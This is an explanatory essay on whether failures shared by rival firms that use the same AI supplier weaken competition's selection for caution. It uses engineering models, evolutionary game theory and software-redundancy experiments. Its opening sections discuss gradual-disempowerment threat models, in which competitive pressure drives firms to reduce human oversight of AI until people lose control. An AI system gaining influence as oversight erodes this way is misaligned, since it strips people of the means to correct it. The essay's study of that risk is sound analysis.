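# Common-mode failures among competitors and why they weaken selection for caution

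## What the argument claims

A common-mode failure occurs when several firms or systems fail from one shared cause. Engineers worry about it when a backup uses the same power supply as the machine it backs up. Economists and regulators have a similar worry about industries in which every company rents its software from the same few vendors.

In the dispute over AI and competition, one side holds that competition drives companies to hand more and more decisions to AI systems, until people have little say over the economy. The other side answers that companies which hand over too much will have expensive accidents and lose customers to rivals that supervised their AI more closely. The common-mode argument is that this answer is weaker when rivals depend on the same AI supplier. An accident then tends to hit all of them at about the same time, including the careful ones, so customers have no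 better company to switch to.

Delegation means handing decisions or operations to an automated system, with less human checking. A careful firm pays for checks, fallbacks or independence from its suppliers, while a delegating firm automates further and saves that money. Most companies fall somewhere between the two, and "careful" describes what a firm spends money on, whether or not the spending is worthwhile. In *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, AI risk researcher Tom Davidson objects to treating every handover as a loss, since an AI that reliably served its users' interests might run many things better than people do.

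### Why firms would delegate

In *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (2023), Dan Hendrycks predicted that businesses that let AIs do more of the work would beat those that stayed with human labour, just as a clothing company that insisted on hand looms would lose to mechanised rivals.

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) makes this pressure part of a larger account of how people could lose influence over the economy, culture and the state through many small improvements in AI, without machines seizing power at any one moment and without anyone having to want the outcome. The paper argues that as AI takes over human labour and thinking, people's means of influence, such as votes and consumer choice, weaken. Institutions also lose a reason to serve people as they stop needing their work. On this account, a company that keeps strict human oversight is at a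 "significant competitive disadvantage", and companies that resist reducing oversight lose their place to those that do not.

*The AI Layoff Trap* (Falk and Tsoukalas, 2026) models a related pressure formally. A firm that replaces workers with AI keeps the wage savings, but those workers were also other firms' customers, so the fall in spending is spread across everyone. Each firm knowingly automates past the point that would suit them all, because it gains nothing by holding back alone. More competition and better AI both increase the excess. Falk and Tsoukalas find that, of the remedies they consider, including universal basic income, retraining, taxes on capital income and shares for workers, only a tax on automation removes the problem. The harm in their model is lost consumer demand, not loss of control, so it supports half of the claim, that rational competitors can automate more than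 is good for any of them.

*Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) models competing firms that each choose, based on their own profit, how many AI agents to deploy and how much to spend on verifying the agents' work. A firm's spending on verification depends on how much of the risk from unverified work it bears itself, through legal liability, insurance requirements, disclosure rules or damage to its reputation. Because the firms don't bear the full social cost, they verify too little.

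### The reply that accidents will correct it

The economist Robin Hanson gave an early version of the reply, which Marginal Revolution's *Robin Hanson on AI and existential risk* (2023) quotes at length. He expects many competing organisations to supply many AIs under ordinary law. He argues that when an AI's values turn out wrong, the organisations and their customers "mostly pay the price", so both have good reason to monitor and test. He accepts that firms sometimes pollute, or cheat customers in ways the customers cannot see, but he thinks such cases are rare.

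In *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor say they think poorly controlled AI will make too many errors to make business sense, and that the risks act as "a natural check against ceding too much control". As an example, they compare four driverless-car companies. Waymo had a reputation for caution and the best safety outcomes. Cruise deployed more aggressively, had worse safety outcomes, lost its licence and was about to shut down when they wrote in 2025. Uber had to sell its self-driving unit, which had a notoriously lax safety culture. Tesla had also been aggressive and was facing lawsuits, but they drew no conclusion about its case.

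Narayanan and Kapoor think the link between safety and success among these self-driving car companies is causal. But the sample is only four companies, and regulators who could revoke licences also contributed to the result, in a role they call small but helpful. Each company had also built its own driving system, so a fault at Cruise did not stop Waymo's cars.

They also don't claim that markets always work this way. Garment factories, meatpackers, steamboats, mines and early aviation all went through races to the bottom on safety because companies could push the cost of accidents onto other people. Those races ended once regulation made the companies bear the cost. Social media is their present-day exception, since it is so hard to trace a harm to one product that no company's reputation takes an immediate hit. They also consider a deployer so large that it might take civilisation down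 with it if it went bankrupt, and they regard that risk as a reason to prevent such concentration.

*How to Count AIs* (2026), a legal paper on corporations that AI agents would run, makes the reply in openly evolutionary terms. It argues that some of these agents will share a corporation's powers with other AIs whose goals they have misjudged, and that such corporations "would be ground out of existence", as badly run human firms are today. Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects more generally that Kulveit and colleagues consider feedback that reinforces the danger but leave out feedback that would hinder it, such as opposition, open conflict or a change in public attitudes. Davidson asks how strong the selection for fierce competition is compared with people's self-interest in keeping control, and adds that problems that develop slowly leave time to respond.

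Kulveit and colleagues grant that failure in competition once kept harmful cultural patterns in check. As Davidson reads them, this worked because a culture had to keep its people productive, and it stops working once AI does the work. The common-mode argument is a narrower way to resist the reply, because it does not assume that people have stopped mattering to the economy. It would apply to ordinary firms with ordinary customers.

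### The four premises

1. Competition corrects recklessness only by moving business from firms that fail to firms that do not.
2. Rivals share suppliers, models and practices, so one failure often hits many of them.
3. A failure that hits careful and delegating firms alike leaves their relative position unchanged.
4. Widespread failure draws a rescue, which shrinks any difference that remains.

The conclusion is that common-mode failures do not select for caution. Selection here means the shift of customers, capital and staff from firms that do worse to firms that do better. It differs from competitive pressure, a distinction *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025) also draws, because competitors can be under pressure where nothing is able to adapt. If five firms compete on price for years and their market shares don't change, selection has not happened.

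No single author seems to have joined the four premises into one argument. The premises have separate histories, and the oldest is the idea that markets work by selection. *LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market* (Pilgrim, Krupenye and colleagues, 2026) cites the economists Armen Alchian, writing in 1950, and Richard Nelson and Sidney Winter, and demonstrates this selection in a small simulated market. Twenty AI agents, running on the same language model and differing only in their written instructions, answered arithmetic problems for pay. An agent whose balance fell below zero went bankrupt. A new agent then replaced it, using an altered copy of the instructions of one of the five most profitable survivors.

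In one version of this market, every answer earned 100 units and a wrong one cost 500. Over 25 rounds, average accuracy rose from 37% to 94%. In another version, mistakes cost nothing and agents paid for each token, or fragment of text, they produced. Accuracy fell from 37% to 10%, although nobody had set out to reward wrong answers. The agents never learned the payment rule and received no feedback, so the change came from which agents went bankrupt and which ones the newcomers copied. When the experimenters removed agents at random instead, accuracy rose to 67%, which could be due to chance over ten runs. In this toy task, which illustrates the first premise, the market selected for accuracy only when mistakes bankrupted the agents that made them but not the others.

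The word "only" in that premise is open to challenge, because firms can also learn. *Competition and Anomalies Redux* (2026) studied how US car dealers chose between two tiers of contract offered by a manufacturer. Competition improved the choices by leading dealers to decide better, with little sign that it drove out the ones who decided badly. If the fear of losing customers leads a delegating firm to add checks, caution can spread without any customers switching firms.

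Writers on financial regulation and on algorithms have argued that firms relying on the same model or algorithm can fail together. *The AI Resilience Gap* (2026), which deals with finance in the United Kingdom, points out that when a sector builds its services on the same few outside models, it takes on a dependency that no single firm can see from its own position or remove with its own controls. A fault in a widely used model is then "felt simultaneously across every firm that relies on it". According to *When Shippers Become Algorithms* (2026), Jon Kleinberg and Manish Raghavan found in 2021 that general welfare can fall when many decision-makers adopt the same algorithm, even if it is better than any alternative each of them has, because their errors then coincide.

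A shared supplier is a vendor that several competitors depend on, and AI has few large ones. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) repeats an estimate that, by late 2025, three companies supplied 88% of the market for language models that businesses access through a programming interface. Market share is weak evidence that these suppliers would fail together, because they could fail at different times and a customer may keep a second supplier in reserve.

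The premise about relative position is closer to arithmetic, and it depends entirely on competitors being harmed alike. The premise about rescue comes from the "too many to fail" problem in banking economics, in which a government that would let one firm fail steps in when many get into trouble together.

### Five payroll firms

Suppose five firms, Ash, Birch, Cedar, Dogwood and Elm, run payroll for small employers. All use the same AI supplier to work out tax and deductions, and each takes in £10 million a year. Cedar, Dogwood and Elm are delegating firms, with costs of £8 million each. Ash and Birch are careful, and each spends a further £1 million on staff who recheck the pay runs and on an older program to fall back on. In a year when the supplier doesn't fail, a careful firm makes a profit of £1 million and a delegating firm £2 million, so the delegating firms can cut prices.

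Now Elm makes a mistake of its own by letting the system change employers' records without review, and thousands of people receive the wrong pay. Elm pays £5 million in compensation, makes a £3 million loss for the year and loses customers to the other four firms. Risk that affects firms independently of one another is called idiosyncratic risk, and this is the kind the reply concerns. If Ash and Birch have fewer such years than their rivals, they will grow.

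In another year the supplier sends out a faulty update and every pay run in the industry goes wrong. This is an aggregate risk, meaning one that hits many firms at once. The checkers at Ash and Birch miss the error because they compare the results with tables from the same supplier. Each of the five firms pays £5 million in compensation, and angry customers have no better firm to move to. The careful firms lose £4 million that year and the delegating firms lose £3 million. The £1 million difference is the cost of the checks, the same as in a quiet year.

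Suppose instead that the checks catch part of the error, so that Ash and Birch pay £4 million and the others £5 million. All five finish £3 million down, and the checks have paid for themselves that year. But because wages are in disorder at half the country's small employers, the government covers half of each firm's compensation. Ash and Birch end up £1 million down and the delegating firms only half a million, because the firms that did more damage received more help. A collective rescue is public or private aid that comes because many firms are in trouble at once.

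The figures were chosen to produce this result. If Ash's older program had worked, Ash would have paid no compensation and could have taken customers from every rival that went down, which might have made the year better for it than any year without a failure. Two measures help distinguish these cases. Within-type correlation is how far firms of the same type, such as Ash and Birch, do well or badly together. Cross-type correlation is how far careful and delegating firms, such as Ash and Elm, do so. The common-mode argument depends on cross-type correlation.

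Courts, customers and regulators could still change the outcome for these firms, in either direction. If employers sue, a court may treat custom, the industry's usual practice, as evidence of what reasonable care requires, so if most payroll firms skip the rechecking, Elm can cite that in its defence. If outsiders cannot tell the five firms apart, the firms share a single reputation, known as a reputation commons, and Ash loses customers because of Elm's blunder too. The firms might set common standards and police one another. Or the government might supervise the supplier directly, as financial regulators can when they treat a supplier as a critical third party because its failure could harm many financial firms.

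## Why selection depends on relative differences

The first premise, that competition corrects recklessness only by moving business between firms, has its roots in *Uncertainty, Evolution, and Economic Theory* (Alchian, 1950). Alchian asked what economists could still predict if firms did not know how to maximise their profits. He thought firms were usually in this position, because every action has a range of possible outcomes and nobody knows which one will happen.

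In Alchian's example, thousands of travellers set out from Chicago on roads they pick at random, and only one road has petrol stations. Soon the only people still moving are on that road, and an onlooker might praise their foresight. If the petrol moves to another road, the pattern of travel changes although no traveller has changed course. He thought industries could change in the same way. When wages rise, firms with fewer workers relative to their capital have lower costs and become more common, even if no manager has adjusted his workforce.

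In Alchian's account, a firm survives by making a profit, and profits go to firms that are better than their "actual competitors". He compared this to a race, which the fastest runner wins even if everyone is loafing. An industry in which every firm checks its AI too little could therefore survive for a long time.

But Alchian also wrote that firms which suffer losses disappear, which is a different test. In an ordinary year both tests give the same result, because the slowest firms are also the ones losing money. In the year when the payroll supplier sends out its faulty update, all five firms lose money, so all five are in danger by the loss test even though their positions in the race have barely changed. Much of the dispute over the first premise is about which test applies.

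Alchian also warned that the more uncertain the world is, the more likely profits are to go to venturesome and lucky people rather than careful people who gather facts. He used an example from the mathematician Émile Borel, in which two million Parisians pair off and toss a coin every second, eight hours a day, and each pair stops when both players have won the same number of tosses. After ten years, about a hundred pairs would still be playing. A delegating firm's ten good years might likewise be due to luck, and its customers would have trouble telling.

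### The replicator equation

Evolutionary game theory turns the race into mathematics. It studies populations made up of several types, each with its own way of behaving, in which the types that do better become more common. Hofbauer and Sigmund (2003), in *Evolutionary Game Dynamics*, survey the field and give its central equation, the replicator equation. Write xᵢ for the share of the population that belongs to type i, fᵢ for that type's payoff, and f̄ for the average payoff across the whole population. Then

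dxᵢ/dt = xᵢ (fᵢ − f̄)

In words, a type's share grows at a rate equal to the gap between its own payoff and the average.

If a disaster lowers every type's payoff by the same amount, L, each payoff falls to fᵢ − L. The average falls to f̄ − L because the shares add up to one. The gap between them is (fᵢ − L) − (f̄ − L) = fᵢ − f̄, as before, so L has no effect on the shares, however large it is.

With only two types, the equation becomes simpler still. If x is the share of delegating firms, and D and C are the payoffs of delegating and careful firms,

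dx/dt = x(1 − x)(D − C)

The two payoffs affect the types' shares only through the difference between them. Hofbauer and Sigmund also start from a model of population sizes, where the total can rise or fall, and show that a basic growth rate shared by all types drops out when sizes are converted into shares. The equation for shares is therefore the same whether the industry as a whole is growing or shrinking.

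One reason the replicator equation from biology might apply to firms, which don't reproduce, is that they copy each other. *Imitation dynamics and the replicator equation* (2024) cites a proof that the equation describes imitation in the limit of an infinitely large population. Alchian also gave imitation the role that heredity plays in biology, since firms look for what successful enterprises have in common and copy it.

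The equation's assumption of an infinite population is a limitation because it leaves out chance. In an industry of five firms, one lost contract or bad hire could outweigh a small, steady advantage for years.

### A shared failure in numbers

Suppose careful firms grow 5% every year, in revenue or customers, as long as no failure reaches them. Delegating firms grow 12% in an ordinary year, but one year in ten a failure halves their size. These figures are invented.

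If the failure spares the careful firms, they more than double in size relative to their rivals that year. The common-mode argument concerns failures that hit both types, and in the simplest version both lose the same proportion. Delegating firms end the bad year with 0.50 instead of 1.12, about 45% of what they would have had in an ordinary year. Careful firms also keep about 45%, ending with about 0.47 instead of 1.05.

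| | Careful firms | Delegating firms | Delegating divided by careful |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary year | 1.05 | 1.12 | 1.067 |
| Failure year | 0.47 | 0.50 | 1.067 |
| Ten years with one failure | 0.73 | 1.39 | 1.91 |
| Ten years with two failures | 0.32 | 0.62 | 1.91 |

Delegating firms gain 6.7% on careful firms every year, including years with failures. More frequent or more destructive failures change the first two columns but not the last. In the decade with two failures, both types shrink badly, but the delegating firms' lead is the same as in the decade with one.

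Delegating firms also gain share slowly. At this rate, they would grow from half of the industry to about 66% in ten years, and from a tenth to nine tenths in about 68 years. So if careful firms vanish sooner, imitation is a likelier cause than differences in growth.

The losses cancel only if the firms lose the same proportion. An equal loss in pounds would not cancel if the firms were of different sizes, since £5 million of compensation does far more damage to a firm that takes in £10 million than to one that takes in £100 million. Caution must also give no protection in the bad year, as when the checkers at Ash and Birch compared the pay runs with the supplier's own tables.

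### When the size of the loss matters

An obvious objection is that absolute losses matter too, because a firm that runs out of money closes even if it has kept its market share and its rivals are in just as much trouble.

John Maynard Keynes (1931), in *The Consequences to the Banks of the Collapse of Money Values*, described a threshold of this kind. Banks lend only part of the value of a loan's collateral, and the rest is their margin. Keynes put the usual margin on marketable assets at 20 to 30%, and regarded 50% as highly conservative. A bank is hardly affected until prices fall by more than the margin, after which it bears the further losses. By August 1931 the shares of leading companies in most countries had fallen by an average of 40 to 50%, and Keynes believed an honest valuation would show that a significant proportion of the world's banks were insolvent. He added that there is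 a degree of deflation "which no bank can stand".

However, a threshold does not always help careful firms. In the year of the faulty update, Ash and Birch lose £4 million each, including what they spent on checks, while the delegating payroll firms lose £3 million each. If every firm has £3.5 million in the bank, Ash and Birch go under and the other three survive. If every firm has £2 million, all five go under, and the failure favours neither type.

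A larger reserve would help Ash and Birch. If each of them held £5 million and the other three held £2 million each, the same update would bankrupt Cedar, Dogwood and Elm and leave Ash and Birch with the whole market. The same is true of Keynes's banks, where a 40% fall in prices ruins a bank with a 25% margin but leaves one with a 50% margin covered. This is the strongest case against the premise, because the shock is shared and the result still favours caution.

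The reserve has to make a large difference to which firms survive, though. In the running example, delegating firms grow by a factor of 1.91 relative to careful ones over a decade with one shared failure. To cancel that, the failure would have to bankrupt about 48% of the delegating firms, measured by size, and none of the careful ones, assuming the survivors divide the bankrupt firms' customers in proportion to their own size. Delegating firms can also build reserves more easily. Cedar makes £2 million in a quiet year and could save £5 million in two and a half years, while Ash would need five years, but Cedar might spend the money on lower prices instead.

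Customers can also leave the industry. Small employers might go back to running payroll themselves, forming a third type that the supplier's failures don't affect. If this group neither grows nor shrinks, it stands at 1.00 after a decade with one failure, ahead of the careful firms at 0.73 and behind the delegating firms at 1.39. After a decade with two failures, it is ahead of both. Repeated disasters can therefore shrink a reckless industry, but the careful firms in it shrink faster than the delegating firms.

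Entrants work in a similar way. A foreign payroll firm with a different supplier doesn't share the loss, so the loss no longer cancels out when that firm is compared with the other five. One rival outside the shared dependency is enough for competition to correct recklessness, but that rival has to exist. In the replicator equation, a type whose share is zero stays at zero, and Alchian likewise stressed that success comes from among the actions actually tried. Newcomers who copy the most profitable survivors, as they did in the simulated market of Pilgrim and colleagues, would increase delegation.

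### Managers judged against their peers

Firms can also learn caution, as the US car dealers learned to choose better contracts. This learning depends on managers, who are also compared with their peers.

Keynes wrote that a "sound" banker is one who, when ruined, is ruined "in a conventional and orthodox way along with his fellows", so that nobody can blame him, rather than one who foresees danger and avoids it. Alchian saw a similar pattern in business generally. Imitation spares managers from making decisions that become "inexcusable" if they turn out wrong, while people who depart from the usual rules and fail look reckless afterwards.

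Scharfstein and Stein (1990), in *Herd Behavior and Investment*, model two managers who decide one after the other whether to make an investment. Each has a private signal about whether it will pay off. Able managers receive informative signals and the others receive noise, but no manager knows which kind he is. Managers care only about how able the labour market thinks they are. The key assumption is that able managers tend to make the same mistakes, because some of what decides an investment's value is unpredictable, whereas the mistakes of less able managers are random. Two managers who make the same choice therefore look more able than two who disagree, even when the investment fails, so the second manager copies the first and ignores his own signal. Moreno de Barreda (2011), in *Reputational Herding*, describes this effect as sharing the blame.

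Ten years later Ottaviani and Sørensen (2000), in a comment also titled *Herd Behavior and Investment*, showed that managers in this model would usually copy each other even if their mistakes were unrelated. Suppose everyone thinks a new automated system is 55% likely to pay off, and a manager's private signal is right 65% of the time. Elm's manager gets a good signal and buys the system, which raises the estimate to about 69%. Birch's manager gets a bad signal, which brings it back to 55%. Buying is still more likely than not to look right afterwards, so he buys too. If the system earns £1 million when it works and loses £2 million when it doesn't, Birch would lose £350,000 on average.

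Birch's manager copies Elm here because Elm's choice is evidence about what will work, and he gains nothing from Elm failing alongside him. Herding is therefore weak evidence that failure harms a manager less when competitors fail too. That claim depends on managers making related mistakes, which Ottaviani and Sørensen say strengthen an existing tendency to herd.

A shared supplier would correlate the mistakes of able and less able managers, so a joint failure would be weak evidence about any one of them. Devenow and Welch (1996) describe models in which managers "hide in the herd" so that nobody can evaluate them, and these models seem to fit this case better.

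*Why Bank Credit Policies Fluctuate* (Rajan, 1994) applies the idea to lending. Bank managers with short horizons roll over loans to failing borrowers because admitting the losses would damage the managers' reputation for competence. How strict they are then depends partly on how strict other banks are. Rajan supported the theory with evidence from the New England banking crisis of the early 1990s, which covers only one region and one kind of business.

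In *Investment Busts, Reputation, and the Temptation to Blend in with the Crowd*, Grenadier, Malenko and Strebulaev model managers who put off closing bad projects to protect their reputations. When a common shock forces some firms to close projects, managers whose projects are bad enough close theirs too, even if the shock didn't affect them. In the payroll example, Elm's manager could wait for the supplier's next outage and write off his own blunders that week. Outsiders would then find it harder to learn which firms had been careless, and even a small shared failure could hide many individual mistakes.

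The evidence from outside banking is less direct. Ottaviani and Sørensen cite findings that security analysts' prediction errors are correlated. Herding would produce this correlation, but so would analysts reading the same news. Not all managers have the same reason to follow the crowd. *The delegated portfolio management problem* (2009) presents a model in which, under some conditions, fund managers with good reputations pay for their own information and those with poor reputations copy. The model also implies that when regulators require funds to disclose their holdings more often, they protect investors but make copying easier.

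## What counts as a common-mode failure

Whether a failure leaves rivals' positions unchanged depends on how much of it they share. Reliability engineers have studied the same question in machines since the 1970s, because a backup is only useful if it works when the main system doesn't. Rausand and Lundteigen point out in their university lecture slides, *Common Cause Failures (CCFs)*, that engineers have never settled on one definition. In the nuclear industry's version, two or more components are in a failed state at the same time, or within a short interval, as a direct result of a shared cause. IEC 61508, an international standard for safety equipment, counts only cases in which the whole system fails. The definition used by the NRC, the US nuclear regulator, is broader and includes components that would have failed if they had been needed. By that test, Cedar has failed as soon as it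 installs the payroll supplier's faulty update, even if its next pay run isn't until Friday.

In strict usage, "common cause" is the wider term. *Common Cause Failures and Ultra Reliability* (Jones, 2012) divides common cause failures into common event failures, where a single external event causes the damage, and common mode failures, where two systems fail in the same way for the same reason, possibly at different times. The argument about competition covers both kinds, so "common-mode" has the wider meaning in that argument.

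Rausand and Lundteigen split a shared cause into a root cause and a coupling factor. The root cause is the most basic fault, which must be corrected to stop the failure from happening again. The coupling factor is whatever the components have in common that exposes them all to that fault. In the payroll industry, the faulty update is the root cause and the common supplier is the coupling factor. The supplier could address the root cause by testing its updates better, but the payroll firms would have to remove the coupling by choosing different suppliers.

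### Cascades, outside shocks and coincidences

In a cascade, one failure causes the next. In *Minimizing correlated failures in distributed systems*, Amazon Web Services engineer Joe Magerramov describes the usual form, in which one component fails, its load moves to the next, and the extra load brings that one down too. It would be a cascade if Elm's system crashed, its customers sent their pay runs to Cedar, and Cedar then crashed under the strain. By the end of the week, this might look just like a failure of the shared supplier. But a firm with spare capacity could stop a cascade and keep the customers, while the same capacity would not help it against a faulty update.

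A pandemic can hit firms that have no supplier in common. Engineers would often count it as a common cause, like a flood in a room that holds both a pump and its backup. Like the failure of a shared supplier, it drops out of the replicator equation if every firm loses the same proportion. But payroll firms can change their supplier, whereas they can't opt out of a pandemic. Handing more work to AI also exposes a firm more to its AI supplier's failures, though it might expose the firm less to a disease that keeps staff at home.

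Some joint failures are coincidences. If each of the five payroll firms independently has a serious outage in one week out of fifty, two or more will have one in the same week about once every five years. A single week in which two firms have outages is therefore weak evidence of a shared cause. Joint failures are better evidence when they happen more often than chance would produce.

### The beta-factor model

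Suppose a power station has two backup pumps, and each fails once in 100 demands. If the failures are independent, they fail together once in 10,000 demands.

K. N. Fleming introduced the beta-factor model in 1975 to allow for shared causes, and Rausand and Lundteigen call it perhaps the most common approach across industries. A fraction β of each pump's failures comes from causes that hit both pumps, and the rest are independent. If p is the chance that one pump fails, the chance that both fail is about

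[(1 − β)p]² + βp

With p at 0.01 and β at 0.1, the first term is 0.009 squared, or 0.000081, and the second is 0.001. Their sum is about 0.00108, or 11 in 10,000. When a tenth of failures have a shared cause, the chance that both fail is therefore almost eleven times what simple multiplication gives.

A third pump hardly helps. The table gives the number of times in 10,000 demands that every pump fails.

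| Pumps | No shared causes | 1% of failures shared | 10% of failures shared |
|---|---|---|---|
| One | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Two | 1 | 2.0 | 10.8 |
| Three | 0.01 | 1.0 | 10.0 |

Adding pumps cannot reduce the total below the second term, βp. *Common Cause Failures Dominate and Defeat Redundancy* (Jones, 2025), a NASA review, makes the same point. It estimates that shared failures are typically a tenth of all failures and concludes that adding more than two or three identical units usually gains little. The checklist in IEC 61508 gives values of β between 0.5% and 10%, depending on the equipment.

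O'Connor's *The Danger of Common Cause Failure* cites studies in which shared causes account for 20% to 80% of the time that reactor safety systems are unavailable. These figures are compatible with a β of a tenth, because redundancy keeps most independent failures from disabling the system but does not protect against shared ones. In the two-pump example, shared causes account for a tenth of each pump's failures but over nine tenths of the occasions when both pumps are down.

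The model crudely assumes that every pump fails whenever a shared cause occurs, and engineers often set β by judgement or from a checklist. Rausand and Lundteigen mention criticism that the scores in the IEC checklist seem arbitrary. The value of one tenth is also for equipment, and there is no reason competing companies should have the same one.

### Programs written separately

Software is a closer comparison with rival firms, because different people can write programs to do the same job. Hardware units often wear out at different times, but every copy of a program has the same design faults. In the 1970s computer scientists proposed N-version programming as a remedy. Several teams write the same program separately, all the versions run at once, and the system uses the majority answer. This works well only if the teams make different mistakes.

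Knight and Leveson (1986), in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*, tested whether separately written programs fail independently. They had 27 students at the University of Virginia and the University of California, Irvine each write a program from the same specification, and told them not to discuss it with each other. The program had to decide from radar readings whether to launch an interceptor at a missile. Each program had to pass 200 random tests to be accepted, with a different set for each so that the tests would not remove the same mistakes from every program. They then ran all 27 programs on a million random inputs and compared the answers with those of a heavily checked reference program.

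Individually, the programs were very reliable. Six never failed, and 23 of the 27 were right on more than 99.9% of the inputs. But at least two programs failed together on 1,255 inputs, and eight failed together on two inputs. Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming* (2026), a blog post that reworks the figures, estimates that independent failures would produce 127 inputs with at least two programs failing together.

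Programs written at the two universities failed on the same inputs. Four students compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles themselves, which works in exact arithmetic but can fail when a computer rounds. More than one student tested whether three points lay on a straight line by checking for an angle of zero, and forgot that the angle could also be 180 degrees. Knight and Leveson considered one possible explanation, that some parts of a problem are harder for everybody, and did not blame the specification.

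Supporters of N-version programming, including Algirdas Avizienis of UCLA and several of his former students, objected that the programs were a small class project with too little testing, and that a stricter process would have removed most of the faults. UCLA's own experiment, with six programs in six languages, had only one identical pair among the 82 faults found before acceptance. Knight and Leveson responded in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment* that counting identical faults was the wrong measure, since two different mistakes can make two programs fail on the same input. They could find no test of independence in the UCLA papers. They also argued that UCLA's specification had dictated the algorithms, which left the programmers little room to differ.

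The strongest evidence for Knight and Leveson's side is a later experiment by a NASA-led team, *An experimental evaluation of software redundancy as a strategy for improving reliability*, which used 20 programs from four universities. According to Knight and Leveson, it came to the same conclusion as theirs, and one of their critics was on the team.

Voting still reduced failures in the 1986 experiment. A single program failed on about 700 inputs in a million on average, and a vote among three programs failed on about 40. If the programs had failed independently, the vote would have failed on about one. Butler and Finelli conclude in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* that experiments cannot justify assuming independence at the extremely low failure rates that aircraft need.

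*N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (Ron, Baudry and Monperrus, 2026) repeated the experiment with AI coding agents in place of the students. It used models from several companies and three programming languages, and 48 programs passed the entry tests. Two or more programs failed on the same input for 429 of a million inputs, compared with about 115 expected if the programs failed independently. The most common mistake was to calculate the circle through three points when the task called for the smallest circle containing them.

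Having programs vote in threes cut the average number of failures from 387 to 131. Most of that gain came from outvoting a few bad programs, since the worst single program failed 10,469 times and the worst trio 419 times. Voting could not correct mistakes that two of the three programs shared. These results concern one small program, and the models may have learned from much of the same text. Still, different makers do not guarantee independent failures, whether the makers are students or AI companies.

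### What a second maker is worth

Buying from two makers can be worthwhile even if their products share some faults. *Correlated Failures, Diversification, and Information Security Risk Management* (Chen, Kataria and Krishnan, 2011) models an organisation that can run one program on all its computers or split the computers between two programs. Some attacks work only on the first program, some only on the second and some on both. The more weaknesses the programs share, the more their failures coincide.

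Suppose each program attracts 100 attacks a year, and 20 of these work on both. An organisation that uses one program faces 100 attacks a year that can reach every computer. If it splits its computers equally between the two, it faces 180 attacks, of which 160 can reach only half the computers and 20 can reach them all. Each computer is still open to 100 attacks, so the average damage is the same, but there are fewer disasters and more small incidents. An organisation that dislikes risk would prefer this. Chen and colleagues prove that diversity is better for such an organisation when the two programs attract attacks at similar rates. If the second program attracted many more, the extra damage could outweigh the benefit.

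That organisation owns all the computers, so it gets the whole benefit of avoiding disasters. An industry has no such owner. If Birch moved to a different AI supplier, a single failure could no longer disrupt every payroll in the country, but Birch alone would pay for the move.

### From machines to rivals

A backup pump is useless if whatever stops the main pump also stops the backup. Similarly, a rival firm gives customers somewhere else to go and a basis for comparison, since they can tell that their own firm did badly only if another did better. When both firms fail from the same cause, customers lose both the alternative and the comparison.

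This arithmetic applies less well to competition. Safety engineers worry about the rare occasions when everything fails, and a β of a tenth makes those almost eleven times as common. Competition punishes a firm when it fails and its rivals don't, so with a β of a tenth, Elm can still lose customers over nine in ten of its failures. For the common-mode argument to hold, the shared fraction must be much larger than the one that ruins a backup system.

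The more caution costs, the smaller the share of common-mode failures needed to erase its advantage. Suppose Elm fails one year in five and loses £7.5 million each time (£5 million in compensation and £2.5 million in profit from customers who leave), an average of £1.5 million a year. If Ash's checks cost £1 million a year and prevent all such failures, Ash comes out ahead. But suppose a fraction β of Elm's failures comes from a supplier they share and costs Ash just as much despite its checks. Elm's disadvantage shrinks to (1 − β) × £1.5 million a year, which is less than the cost of the checks once β exceeds a third.

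The argument assumes that shared failures replace some of Elm's own. If they were added to Elm's own failures instead, Elm would still lose £1.5 million a year that Ash avoids, and caution would be as profitable as before. The argument is therefore most plausible where a shared supplier makes individual firms more reliable. For example, a good AI system might remove most of the mistakes Elm would have made on its own but leave a few large ones that all firms make together.

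### Same supplier, same model, same practice

The simplest reason rivals fail together is that they share a supplier. In July 2024 a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed Windows computers at airlines, banks and hospitals on the same day. Everyone notices this kind of failure at once, and its cause is usually easy to trace.

A fallback can also be shared. Magerramov was working from home during the COVID-19 pandemic when his internet provider had an outage in his neighbourhood. He switched to a different company's mobile connection, which slowed down because many of his neighbours had done the same. Five payroll firms with the same backup supplier could have this problem. Suppliers can also limit the damage. Amazon divides its data centres into separate zones, and its automatic patching system never patches two zones at once.

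Rivals can also depend on the same AI model even when they buy from different vendors. In *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*, Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026) had twelve language models write solutions to 224 programming problems and then tested majority votes among the solutions. Votes among three programs achieved 43% of the improvement that independent failures would have allowed, and less than 30% when the same model had written all three. Changing the programming language or the prompt mattered much less than changing the model. A payroll firm that writes its own instructions for the same model its rivals use therefore probably does not make its failures much more independent of theirs, although how often different companies' models fail together is a separate question.

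A flaw in a shared model can show up at different firms at different times, because only certain inputs trigger it. Elm might get a rare type of tax case wrong in March, and Cedar might get the same type wrong in June. Competition relies on customers leaving firms that make mistakes, but customers who left Elm for Cedar in April would have moved to a firm with the same flaw.

The third kind of coupling is a shared practice, which needs no common vendor. O'Connor gives the example of Eastern Air Lines Flight 855, whose three engines all failed because missing O-ring seals had let their oil leak out. The plane had three engines so that it could survive losing one, but the same maintenance lapse affected all of them. Keynes's banks were in a similar position in 1931, since they had separate owners and borrowers but lent against much the same margins. In the payroll industry, each firm might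 build its own AI system and still skip the recheck in the last week of the tax year because every other firm does. A regulator who checked the five firms' supplier lists would not detect this shared practice.

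## How often AI systems at different firms fail together

Rivals that share a supplier, a model or a habit weaken competition only if they often fail together. Research on this problem in AI began with the milder question of whether sharing an algorithm can do harm even when nothing fails.

### Why rivals pick the same algorithm

Algorithmic monoculture means that many decision-makers rely on the same algorithm. The name comes from farming, where one disease can destroy every field planted with the same crop. *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare* (Kleinberg and Raghavan, 2021) models monoculture without any shock comparable to a crop disease. Two firms each hire one person from the same group of candidates. A firm can rank the candidates with its own recruiter or buy a ranking from a vendor. The vendor's ranking is more accurate than either recruiter's, but every buyer gets the same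 list. The firms hire in random order, and each takes the highest person on its list who is still available.

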